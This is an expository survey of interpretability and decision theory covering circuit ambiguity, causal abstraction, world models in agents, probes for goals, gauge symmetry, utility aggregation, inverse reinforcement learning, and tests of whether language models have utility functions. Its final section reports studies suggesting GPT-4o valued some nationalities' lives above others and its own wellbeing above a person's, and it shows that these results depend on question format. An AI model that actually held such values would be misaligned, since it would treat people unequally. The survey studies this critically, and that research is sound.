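| Inputs A, B | Unit 1: A + B | Unit 2: A + B − 1, or 0 if negative | Unit 3: A − B, or 0 if negative | Unit 4: B − A, or 0 if negative | Output | Output from units 1 and 2 only | Output from units 3 and 4 only |
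|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 compute "at least one, but not both", and units 3 and 4 compute "A without B, or B without A". Each pair is a circuit, a part of the network that does the network's whole task by itself. We can also interpret unit 1 in two ways. It computes "A or B" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and "A and B" if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both interpretations are consistent with the rest of the network.

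In a real network with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started from algorithms and looked for places where the network might run them. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 places that passed every test, with some for each algorithm. They had already excluded trivial variations, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

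As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

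These counts overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two circuits as incompatible explanations, but a network can contain both. The full explanation of the four-unit network is that it computes XOR twice and adds the results. The two readings of unit 1 do conflict, but partly because we used only two values to describe a quantity that has three. Méloux and colleagues considered only explanations made of two-valued logic gates, so allowing a wider range of components might remove some of the ambiguity.

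They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one more unit.

### An algorithm for every network

Transplanting activations is a stricter test than watching a network run. Suppose a network takes two pairs of letters and outputs yes if the letters match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For AA BC the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. We suspect that some part of the network records whether the first pair matches. We run the network on DE FF, where the first pair doesn't match, and copy that part's activations into the run on AA BC. If we are right, the network should now output yes, as it would if neither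 pair matched.

If such transplants always have the predicted effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on this task. Researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units, but they could after rotating the space of activations. A rotation is a linear map, and most research of this kind allows only linear maps.

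Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial if we allow any reversible map. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
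- The network solves the task.

For any algorithm that solves the same task, there is then some map under which every transplant of this kind gives the result the algorithm predicts. Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them and then choose activations that produce the required answer. This means the map performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

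Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben went to the bar, and Ben gave a mango to", where the answer is Ann. They looked for an algorithm that records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched it perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it to trained models that were too small to do the task, although their theorem doesn't cover such models.

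Some maps were hard to learn. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first item and works out the answer later. Even the non-linear maps matched this algorithm only about half the time, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

### Putnam's argument and the choice of maps

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. On his argument, even a rock implements a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock's physical state changes slightly every minute, so over four minutes it passes through four states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B.

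David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than matching one sequence of events. The machine's states must have components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The definitions of A and B don't divide the rock into such parts or specify what it would have done if something had disturbed it.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem is harder to answer. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the mapped network does have separate components that respond correctly to interventions. Chalmers's conditions therefore don't exclude the contrived maps. We have to restrict the maps themselves, much as Elliott restricted the ways of rewriting degrees of belief.

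Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because we can use each map to control it, but they deny that every one of them explains what it does. We usually want an explanation to cover inputs we haven't tested. If a network really compares pairs, it should also be able to compare arrows once it can tell "up" from "down", and the same part of the network should record whether two arrows match. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task.

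Sutter and colleagues' experiments also give us a reason to prefer linear maps. In their largest language model, an eight-layer non-linear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, so we can't infer from its success what the model had learned. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance on the task improved. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for any method of interpretation.

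The assumption that networks store information linearly can still be wrong. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in nested, onion-like layers that linear methods miss. Finding a linear map that fits is some evidence that a network uses an algorithm, but failing to find one doesn't rule the algorithm out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation can also be valid without being useful, since every circuit is a valid interpretation of itself.

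### World models that capable agents must have

Some theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must have a certain structure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, we can recover a predictive model of its environment from its policy. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as visiting certain states in order, and then chooses actions.

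Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door that opens 80 per cent of the time. We give it a goal that it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having the door open more than k times. For k = 7, red has a 32 per cent chance of success and blue has 68 per cent, so a robot that chooses well presses blue. For k = 8, the chances are 62 and 38 per cent, so it presses red. We can tell from where it switches that the door opens about eight times in ten.

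This method resembles Savage's use of bets, but we set the goal, so it doesn't matter whether a prize would be worth more to the robot in one state than in another. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities, not the robot's beliefs about them. If we assume instead that the robot does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model.

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another, and with fixed probabilities. The agent doesn't randomise. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action has probability P of leading to a certain state, the error in our estimate of P is at most

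√{2P(1 − P)/[(n − 1)(1 − δ)]}.

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 41 steps, and 0.01 if it can handle 4,001. The proof uses only a small selection of these goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

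They tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can't fully observe. For randomising agents in a fully observed environment, δ must be below one half. The robot's choice of buttons shows why. The chances of success for red and blue add up to one, so a robot that tossed a coin would succeed half the time whatever the door was like. That is always at least half the best possible chance, yet we would learn nothing from the robot's choices.

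Sutter and colleagues' objection has less force here, because Richens and colleagues use the same recovery procedure for every agent rather than fitting a map to each one. But the theorem concerns information in the policy, not how the agent produces its actions. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without doing any planning. Geiger and colleagues likewise note that such theorems don't show how an agent represents anything. Such theorems also don't show what the agent wants, since we supply the goals.

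### Looking for goals

To find a goal inside a network, we need to know what a goal would do there. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state that directs behaviour represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A nerve cell that just triggers a muscle contraction does not meet this condition. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that goals combine with other representations. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch.

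These accounts suggest an experiment in which we change the supposed goal inside the network but not the agent's representation of its surroundings. If we have identified the goal correctly, the agent should find a route to the new one, even around obstacles it hasn't met before. If it merely turns left more often, we have probably found a trigger for that movement rather than a goal.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to detect goal-directedness from activations. They define a policy as goal-directed if it looks more like the product of optimising a reward, especially a reward confined to a few states, than of a less goal-directed process. To imitate this in a language model, they fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, scoring some copies on one random token (a word or part of a word) per text and others on every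 token. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds of copies apart and also worked on models trained with a different set of problems. It placed models scored on ten tokens between the two kinds.

This shows that the training method leaves a detectable trace, but the trace need not be a goal. Scoring one token gives a model less feedback than scoring all of them, so the classifier might be detecting how much the fine-tuning changed the model. These tests read the activations without altering them, so they can't show whether the trace affects what the model does.

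Rajcic and Søgaard could not identify networks' goals from their weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then used probes, small models trained to read information from a network, to predict each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. But reordering or rescaling hidden units changes the weights without changing what a network does, so raw weights are a poor place to look. A probe might do better if it used properties that these changes don't affect, such as the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

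They also argue that a goal can depend on things outside the agent. A mouse may be looking for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. Even a perfect reading of its brain would then reveal only "yellow", and we would need to know about its surroundings to infer "cheese".

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a goal square in grids with walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change its performance, so its success didn't depend on incidental features of the layout. However, a useless key distracted the model, which picked it up in 17 per cent of runs and made 75 per cent of its mistaken moves towards it.

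Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Before the model reasoned about its move, the activations contained more information about the layout and later steps, and afterwards they contained more about the next move. But probes only read activations, so they show that information about the goal is present, not that the model uses the part they read to choose its moves. The model may instead retrieve the goal from the prompt again.

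By contrast, Arghal and colleagues cite research on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the model that affects its predictions. This is evidence of a world model, but not of a goal.

Even a successful intervention might not identify a unique goal direction. Engineers can often change a language model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two activations. Adding 2 to the first activation then has the same effect as adding 1 to each, so the effect gives us no reason to call one direction the goal rather than the other. We have identified only the sum, and only for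 the inputs we tested, because the later layers may treat the two activations differently when the input changes.

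## When does structure that looked surplus turn out to matter?

Structure that looks surplus can matter when we connect a system to another one or change its circumstances. Physicists keep gauge variables partly because systems affect one another through quantities that mean nothing for either system alone. Similarly, the unit of an agent's utility matters once we add several agents' utilities together. Rewards are less like gauge variables, because a difference between two rewards can go undetected in one environment and show up in another.

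### How physical systems couple

In *Why Gauge?*, Rovelli (2013) imagines a world that contains only a fleet of spaceships, whose crews can measure only the distances between ships. If three ships on a line have positions 2, 5 and 9, the crews can measure the gaps of 3 and 4 but not the positions themselves. They could not detect a shift that moved every ship by the same amount, even if that amount changed over time.

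Now a second fleet arrives, with ships at 20 and 26, so its only gap is 6. Separately, the two fleets have three gaps, but together their five ships have four. The new gap is the distance from the last ship of the first fleet to the first ship of the second, 20 − 9 = 11. We can't calculate it from 3, 4 and 6. We need a position from each fleet, although these positions had looked surplus. In general, fleets of N and M ships have N + M − 2 gaps separately and N + M − 1 together. Rovelli concludes that gauge variables are "handles" through which systems couple.

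Describing subsystems separately loses more information in three dimensions. Three distances describe a triangle of particles, so describing two triangles separately takes six numbers. Giulini (2026) calculates in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics* that describing all six particles together takes twelve. The other six numbers give the position and orientation of one triangle relative to the other.

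Similarly, the field F is enough to describe electromagnetism without charged matter in a simply shaped spacetime, but in the standard theory an electron's field interacts with the potential A. Adding dχ to A would change this interaction, so physicists also change the electron's field in a way that keeps the interaction as a whole the same. Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, adds an example from general relativity. A black hole alone in the universe has no meaningful position or velocity, but real black holes move relative to their galaxies.

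Rovelli accepts that, at least outside quantum theory, we can always do without gauge variables by enlarging the system and describing it by its invariants. For the five ships, we would use all four gaps. But then we have to add a variable by hand whenever something new arrives. Gomes (2021), in *Why gauge?*, likewise holds that we need gauge to couple subsystems, and also defends it as a practical aid, because redundant descriptions help physicists build models.

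### Fields made of local pieces

Nguyen, Teh and Wells make the stronger claim that a theory needs all its gauge transformations, including those that seem to do nothing, if it is to have two features they want. It should be local, so that joining fields on small regions produces the field on a large one, and rich enough to include solutions such as the magnetic monopole, a hypothetical north or south pole on its own.

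No single smooth potential can cover a whole sphere around a magnetic monopole. If one did, the magnetic flux out of the northern hemisphere would equal the potential added up along the equator, and the flux out of the southern hemisphere would equal the same sum taken in the opposite direction. The total flux would then be zero, but a monopole's total flux is not zero, so we need one potential for the north and another for the south.

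The two potentials give the same field where they overlap, so a gauge transformation connects them. In the version of the theory with a circle attached to every point, this transformation turns the circles by different angles at different points. As we go once round the equator, the angle has to return to its starting position, so it makes a whole number of turns. That number is the monopole's charge in suitable units. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the theory kept only one way to match the two potentials, we could construct monopoles of only one charge.

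Local pieces of the field F also fit together into a monopole's field, but F alone would allow a charge of any size. Matching the circles restricts the charge to whole numbers.

Bradley and Weatherall accept that the theory needs these transformations but deny that this is a defence of excess structure. Removing the extra transformations would add structure, because it means marking a reference position on every circle. Around a monopole, there is no smooth way to do this for the whole sphere. Bradley and Weatherall compare the marks to a preferred coordinate system for all of spacetime, which is possible in special relativity but not in every model of general relativity. So the version that fails is the one with more structure. Describing the monopole requires the freedom to choose reference positions differently in different places, and this freedom is not an added feature like the paint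 on the billiard balls.

### Adding up utilities

Suppose two agents have to share one option, X or Y. X is worth 3 to the first agent and 0 to the second, and Y is worth 0 to the first and 5 to the second. The sum of utilities favours Y, by 5 to 3. If we double the first agent's utilities, its preferences stay the same, but the sum now favours X, by 6 to 5.

Each of the two agents' utility functions has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Moving either zero adds the same amount to every option's sum, so the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying both agents' utilities by the same positive number doesn't change it either. Only the ratio of the two units affects the ranking. Adding the utilities made this ratio matter, much as the second fleet's arrival made one distance matter.

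In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. Suppose that the preferences of a group and of each of its members satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, and that it prefers one whenever some member prefers it and no member prefers the other. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights, represents the group's preferences. Roughly, this is because the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities, and the group's and members' utilities for a lottery are all averages over its outcomes, so the dependence has to be linear.

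The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Equal weights on the original utilities give the same ranking as weights of 0.5 and 1 after we double the first agent's utilities. Only the product of weight and unit matters, and the agents' own preferences don't determine that product.

Economists disagree about what, if anything, could justify comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so these comparisons are value judgements. Harsanyi thought we make them by imagining ourselves with another person's circumstances and tastes, on the assumption that people are psychologically alike. This assumption is reasonable for two people with similar bodies and upbringings, but it gives little help in comparing a person with a firm. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected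 that Harsanyi used utilities for which a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, although the cubes of these expected utilities would represent the same preferences. A weighted sum of utilities is therefore not automatically a sum of well-being, even if we can compare people.

We could also fix the units by a rule, such as giving each agent's worst option a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. X and Y then tie at 1 each, but adding an option that nobody prefers to either of them can break the tie. If we add Z = (−3, 0), the first agent's utilities become 1 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y beats X by 1.5 to 1. We could instead give each agent's utilities the same variance across the options, but then the result may depend on how many times we count each option, as measures of optimization do.

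We can also combine preferences without comparing units. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose they would get nothing without one, and can agree to choose X with probability p and Y otherwise. The product is 3p × 5(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Doubling the first agent's utilities doubles the product for every p, so the best agreement is still p = 0.5. The unit of utility therefore matters because we chose to add utilities, not just because we combined two agents' preferences.

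### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's lotteries have stated probabilities on which everyone agrees. Suppose instead that Ann thinks rain is 90 per cent likely and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent likely. They consider a bet in which Ann gains 10 and Ben loses 10 if it rains, and the reverse if it doesn't. Each also loses 1 by betting, whatever the weather. Each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7, so both want to bet. But a group that gives them equal weight would reject the bet whatever it believes about rain, because one member's gain cancels the other's loss and the 1 that each loses by betting leaves a total of −2.

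Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that this conflict arises generally in Savage's framework. Except in special cases, such as a group with a dictator, a group can't have a single set of beliefs and utilities and also respect every unanimous preference. One response is to respect unanimity only when members agree about the probabilities. That seems reasonable here, since Ann and Ben both want the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong.

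Another response is to give up the group's single belief and choose the plan with the highest sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. In deciding what to do if it rains, the group then multiplies Ann's utilities by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.1, so their difference in belief has the same effect as giving her utilities nine times the weight of his.

The difference between two descriptions of one agent can also matter when agents are combined. Mr Smith's bets are consistent with his thinking that his wife's operation is 50 per cent likely to succeed. They are also consistent with his thinking that it is 80 per cent likely to succeed but valuing money differently depending on the result. If a hospital averages his probability with a colleague's estimate of 50 per cent, it gets 50 per cent under the first description and 65 per cent under the second.

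### Rewards in a new environment

A reward function can also turn out to matter without a second agent, because we often want to know what an agent would do in new circumstances. In economics, Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy. A model that only fits their old behaviour may then make bad predictions.

Suppose an action leads to the kitchen or the corridor with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for the kitchen and 0 for the corridor then have the same effect as rewards of 2 for each, because both average 2, and an agent with either reward function would choose a guaranteed reward of 3 instead. If we change the building so that the action always leads to the kitchen, the action is worth 4 under the first function and 2 under the second, so only an agent with the first function would now choose it over the guaranteed 3.

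Potential shaping can also stop being harmless. In the earlier example, an agent at Start could go to End through Mid or go there directly. The original rewards were 0 for reaching Mid, 10 for moving on to End, and 5 for the direct route. Shaping with a potential of 10 at Mid changed them to 9, 0 and 5, and the agent's choices stayed the same. The table keeps both sets of rewards and changes the circumstances:

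| Circumstances | Original rewards: through Mid, direct | Shaped rewards: through Mid, direct | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before, with γ = 0.9 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | Yes |
| Any run that reaches Mid ends there | 0, 5 | 9, 5 | No |
| Discount factor falls to γ = 0.4 | 4, 5 | 9, 5 | No |

If the run ends at Mid, the agent keeps the 9 that shaping added but never reaches the later step where shaping took 10 away. If a run that reaches Mid ends there only with probability q, the route through Mid is worth 9(1 − q) under the original rewards, so the agent stops using it when q exceeds about 0.44. Under the shaped rewards, the agent uses that route whatever q is.

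Changing the discount factor causes trouble because the amounts that shaping adds and removes cancel only at the original value. Skalse and Abate give a similar example with three states. They point out that we may therefore be unable to use behaviour in one environment to distinguish two rewards that lead to very different behaviour in another.

### What a second environment reveals

The same sensitivity helps us if we can watch the agent in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much we can learn. Their agents are soft-optimal, and a number λ measures how random their choices are. If we know an agent's policy π in one environment, its reward must have the form

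f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where v can be any function of the states and E is the average over the states s' that the action can lead to. The function v gives the value of being in each state, and the policy tells us nothing about it. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so one number per state remains free.

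Suppose we also know the policy of a second agent with the same reward but a different environment or discount factor. Each agent has its own v, but both formulas must give the same f. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two situations differ enough, the two policies determine f up to an additive constant.

We can see how this works with the agent at Start. Let x be its reward for reaching Mid, y its reward for moving on to End, and z its reward for the direct route. If λ = 1, the logarithm of its odds of going through Mid is x + γy − z. Suppose it goes through Mid 98.2 per cent of the time when γ = 0.9 and 26.9 per cent of the time when γ = 0.4. The equations are then

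x + 0.9y − z = 4
x + 0.4y − z = −1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.5y = 5, so y = 10 and x − z = −5. The original rewards of 0, 10 and 5 fit these values, but the shaped rewards of 9, 0 and 5 don't. So the agent values Mid as a means, which its behaviour with a single discount factor could not show. We still can't tell whether the same amount has been added to x and z, because the agent has to leave Start by one route or the other.

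In practice, the two situations need to differ substantially. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log odds produces an error of 0.2 in y. With 0.9 and 0.89, it produces an error of 10.

A deadline can replace a second environment. Just before the deadline, the agent considers only its immediate reward and any final payment, while earlier it also considers what its actions will lead to. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change over time and we know the final payment, the agent's changing behaviour can reveal the reward up to a constant. This requires enough variety in where its actions lead. If a robot always alternates between two rooms, for instance, we could add c to every reward in one room and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without affecting its choices.

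Some differences between reward functions stay hidden however many environments we use. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two or three environments are enough. It also gives a negative result about variables that the agent can't influence. For example, if the agent can't influence the weather, a reward of 5 for each sunny day adds the same amount to every plan, so the agent's choices can't reveal it.

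An experimenter studying a mouse can rearrange the maze. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that choosing environments well can remove the ambiguity that comes from having too few experiments, but not the ambiguity in how we represent a reward. According to Cao and colleagues, if the reward depends only on the state, the remaining ambiguity is the choice of its zero and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the same two choices open, so rearranging the maze cannot determine how to add a mouse's utility to a cat's.

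### Where the comparison with gauge fails

When Rovelli's fleets meet, the distance between them becomes measurable, but moving both fleets together still makes no detectable difference. The electron's field doesn't reveal the value of A either, because any change of gauge affects both. Rovelli says we can measure gauge variables in the sense that an instrument can measure a system's position relative to the instrument, although the theory of the system alone can't predict the result. Gomes, drawing on the philosopher David Wallace, argues that nothing more is possible because measurement is a physical process. If a symmetry preserves the behaviour of the system and the instrument together, the instrument can't detect what the symmetry changes.

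Nothing compensates in this way for potential shaping when a run ends at Mid. We could restore the balance by adding a penalty of 10 for ending there, which would make the shaped return 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as the original. But this changes the agent's situation as well as its reward. Giulini makes the corresponding distinction in physics. Suppose we triple all the distances in a solution of Newton's equations for gravity but leave the timing unchanged. The result satisfies the equations if we also multiply every mass by 27, but this isn't a symmetry, because changing the masses changes the equations. If the penalty for ending at Mid stays at zero, the original and shaped rewards lead to different choices, so an observer can tell which one the agent has.

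The ratio of two agents' units also becomes observable once a group acts on it. Suppose a committee is indifferent between X and a lottery that gives Y with probability 0.6 and otherwise something worth 0 to both members. Since 0.6 × 5 = 3, the committee must give equal weight to the two utilities as we have written them. But the weights describe how this committee decides, and another committee with the same two members could use different ones, whereas the distance between the fleets doesn't depend on anyone's decision to combine them.

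## How can one test the claim that a language model has a utility function?

We can test the claim by stating what the utility represents, working out which changes to its numbers the data can't detect, and checking which findings still hold after those changes. We also have to vary the questions and the model's situation. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a prominent version of the claim, reporting that large language models have coherent values, some of them disturbing. There is good evidence that large models answer one kind of question consistently. The evidence that they value lives in some countries far above lives in others is weaker, and a later experiment found no sign that the fitted utilities motivate models to do better work.

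### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, called them observations about the state of the world, and asked it to answer "A" or "B" for which implied state it would prefer. They collected 20 answers per pair, ten with the options in each order. They tested 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier.

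The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly from one answer to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ{[μ(x) − μ(y)]/√[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]},

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the square root equals 1, a gap of 1 between the means gives a probability of 84 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 98 per cent.

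Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes, then used them to predict its choices in other pairs. The predictions were right in 92.0 per cent of those pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent when the utilities were fitted to random answers. This test is harder to pass than showing that a model maximises some utility function over whole histories, which is true of any behaviour, because it uses only two numbers per outcome to predict new choices. Accuracy also rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a correlation of 0.76 across models.

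### What the utility stands for

The utilities might only summarise a model's answers to questions of this form. They might also determine how the model ranks gambles, in which case the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. Or they might guide what the model does when nobody asks about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues make this last claim when they describe AIs as "acquiring their own goals and values". Accuracy on held-out pairs supports only the claim about answers to similar questions.

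The wording of the question makes the utilities harder to interpret. A model that compares observations is comparing pieces of news, as Jeffrey's agents do, and the value of news depends on what one already believes. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured, which may assign low utility to observing that cancer has been cured even if it cares about patients as much as other models do. They accept that utilities from different models are therefore not perfectly comparable, but they report little distortion in practice.

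### What the answers leave open

Mazeika and colleagues state that a utility function is unique up to monotonic transformations, which preserve the order of the outcomes. This is correct for error-free choices between outcomes that involve no risk. Their data also include the frequency of each answer, which narrows down the utility function further if the Thurstonian model of errors is right. We can still replace every mean μ with aμ + b and every variance σ² with a²σ², where a is positive, without changing any predicted frequency. Only the zero and unit are then arbitrary, so the sign of a utility is still an artifact of the choice of zero.

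The spacing between utilities depends on the assumed model of errors. Under the Thurstonian model, choice frequencies of 84 and 98 per cent correspond to gaps of 1 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, they correspond to gaps of about 1.67 and 3.76, so the larger gap is 2.25 times the smaller one, not twice. With only 20 answers per pair, each frequency can change only in steps of 5 percentage points, so a few pairs can't show which model of errors is better.

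Lotteries provide a separate check, because choices among them depend on the spacing between utilities as well as their order. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to both lotteries and outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The mismatch was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. This is evidence that the spacing is meaningful in more capable models, although the error may not be small even in those models. They found a similar but weaker trend when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with a future election.

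Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of larger models converge, as measured by cosine similarity. But cosine similarity can change when preferences don't. Suppose one model gives three outcomes utilities of −1, 0 and 1, and another gives them 1, 0 and −1. Their preferences are opposite and the cosine similarity is −1. Adding 10 to every utility changes neither model's preferences, but it raises the similarity to 0.99. We can avoid this by setting each model's average utility to zero, which makes cosine similarity the same as ordinary correlation. The result still depends on the list of outcomes. Two models that disagree about politics can look alike if most of the list consists of non-political outcomes that they rank similarly.

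### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking results concern how a model trades one good for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved in each country and fitted a curve for each:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. They then looked for numbers with equal utility. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

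Exchange rates stay the same under any change of zero and unit, because two outcomes with equal utilities still have equal utilities afterwards. But a single rate can leave out two facts about the curves.

The exchange rate between lives in two countries can depend on the number of lives. Suppose the utility of N lives is ln N in country X and 0.5 ln N + 1 in country Y. One life in Y is then worth about 2.7 lives in X, but a hundred lives in Y are worth only about 27 in X, or 0.27 each. So a claim that one country's lives are worth more is incomplete unless it specifies how many lives are being compared.

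The other is that a large rate can come from a weak preference. Suppose two countries' curves have the same slope a, and one life in the first country is worth ten in the second. The utility gap between equal numbers of lives is then a ln 10. If the square root in the Thurstonian formula equals 1, the model chooses the first country 99 per cent of the time at equal numbers when a = 1, but only 68 per cent of the time when a = 0.2. In the second case the model only mildly favours the first country, but its utility depends so weakly on the number of lives that it takes ten times as many in the second country to offset this.

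### Changing the questionnaire

Some models tend to choose the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. When asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders and treat a constant "A" as a sign of indifference. They argue that models have learned to express indifference this way when a question doesn't allow a neutral answer, and they show that averaging makes the utilities fit much better.

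Averaging would also cancel a simple bonus for coming first, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right. We could tell them apart by varying the sum in small steps. A model that is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car and the car to $2,900. If it still picks whichever option comes first with either sum, and also prefers $3,100 to $2,900, no single utility for the car fits all its choices, and we would have to assign a utility to the position as well.

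*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) develops checks of this kind. When a model answers with a single token, its choice probabilities follow a standard formula from economics, with the logits as utilities. This is true of any prompt, so it isn't evidence of stable preferences. We learn more by checking whether an option keeps its advantage when we change its position in the menu or add other options. The study finds that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the other options tend to occur together. It also includes a control in which an open-weight model was trained to have a known attitude to risk. The method recovered that attitude from menus the model had not seen in training. Since the method can detect a utility function when a model has one, its failures elsewhere are more informative.

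Adding a neutral option greatly changes the results about nationality. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, it ranked some countries above others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers largely result from the question's format. They averaged the ratings and did not fit new exchange rates, so their result doesn't directly replace the ten-to-one figure.

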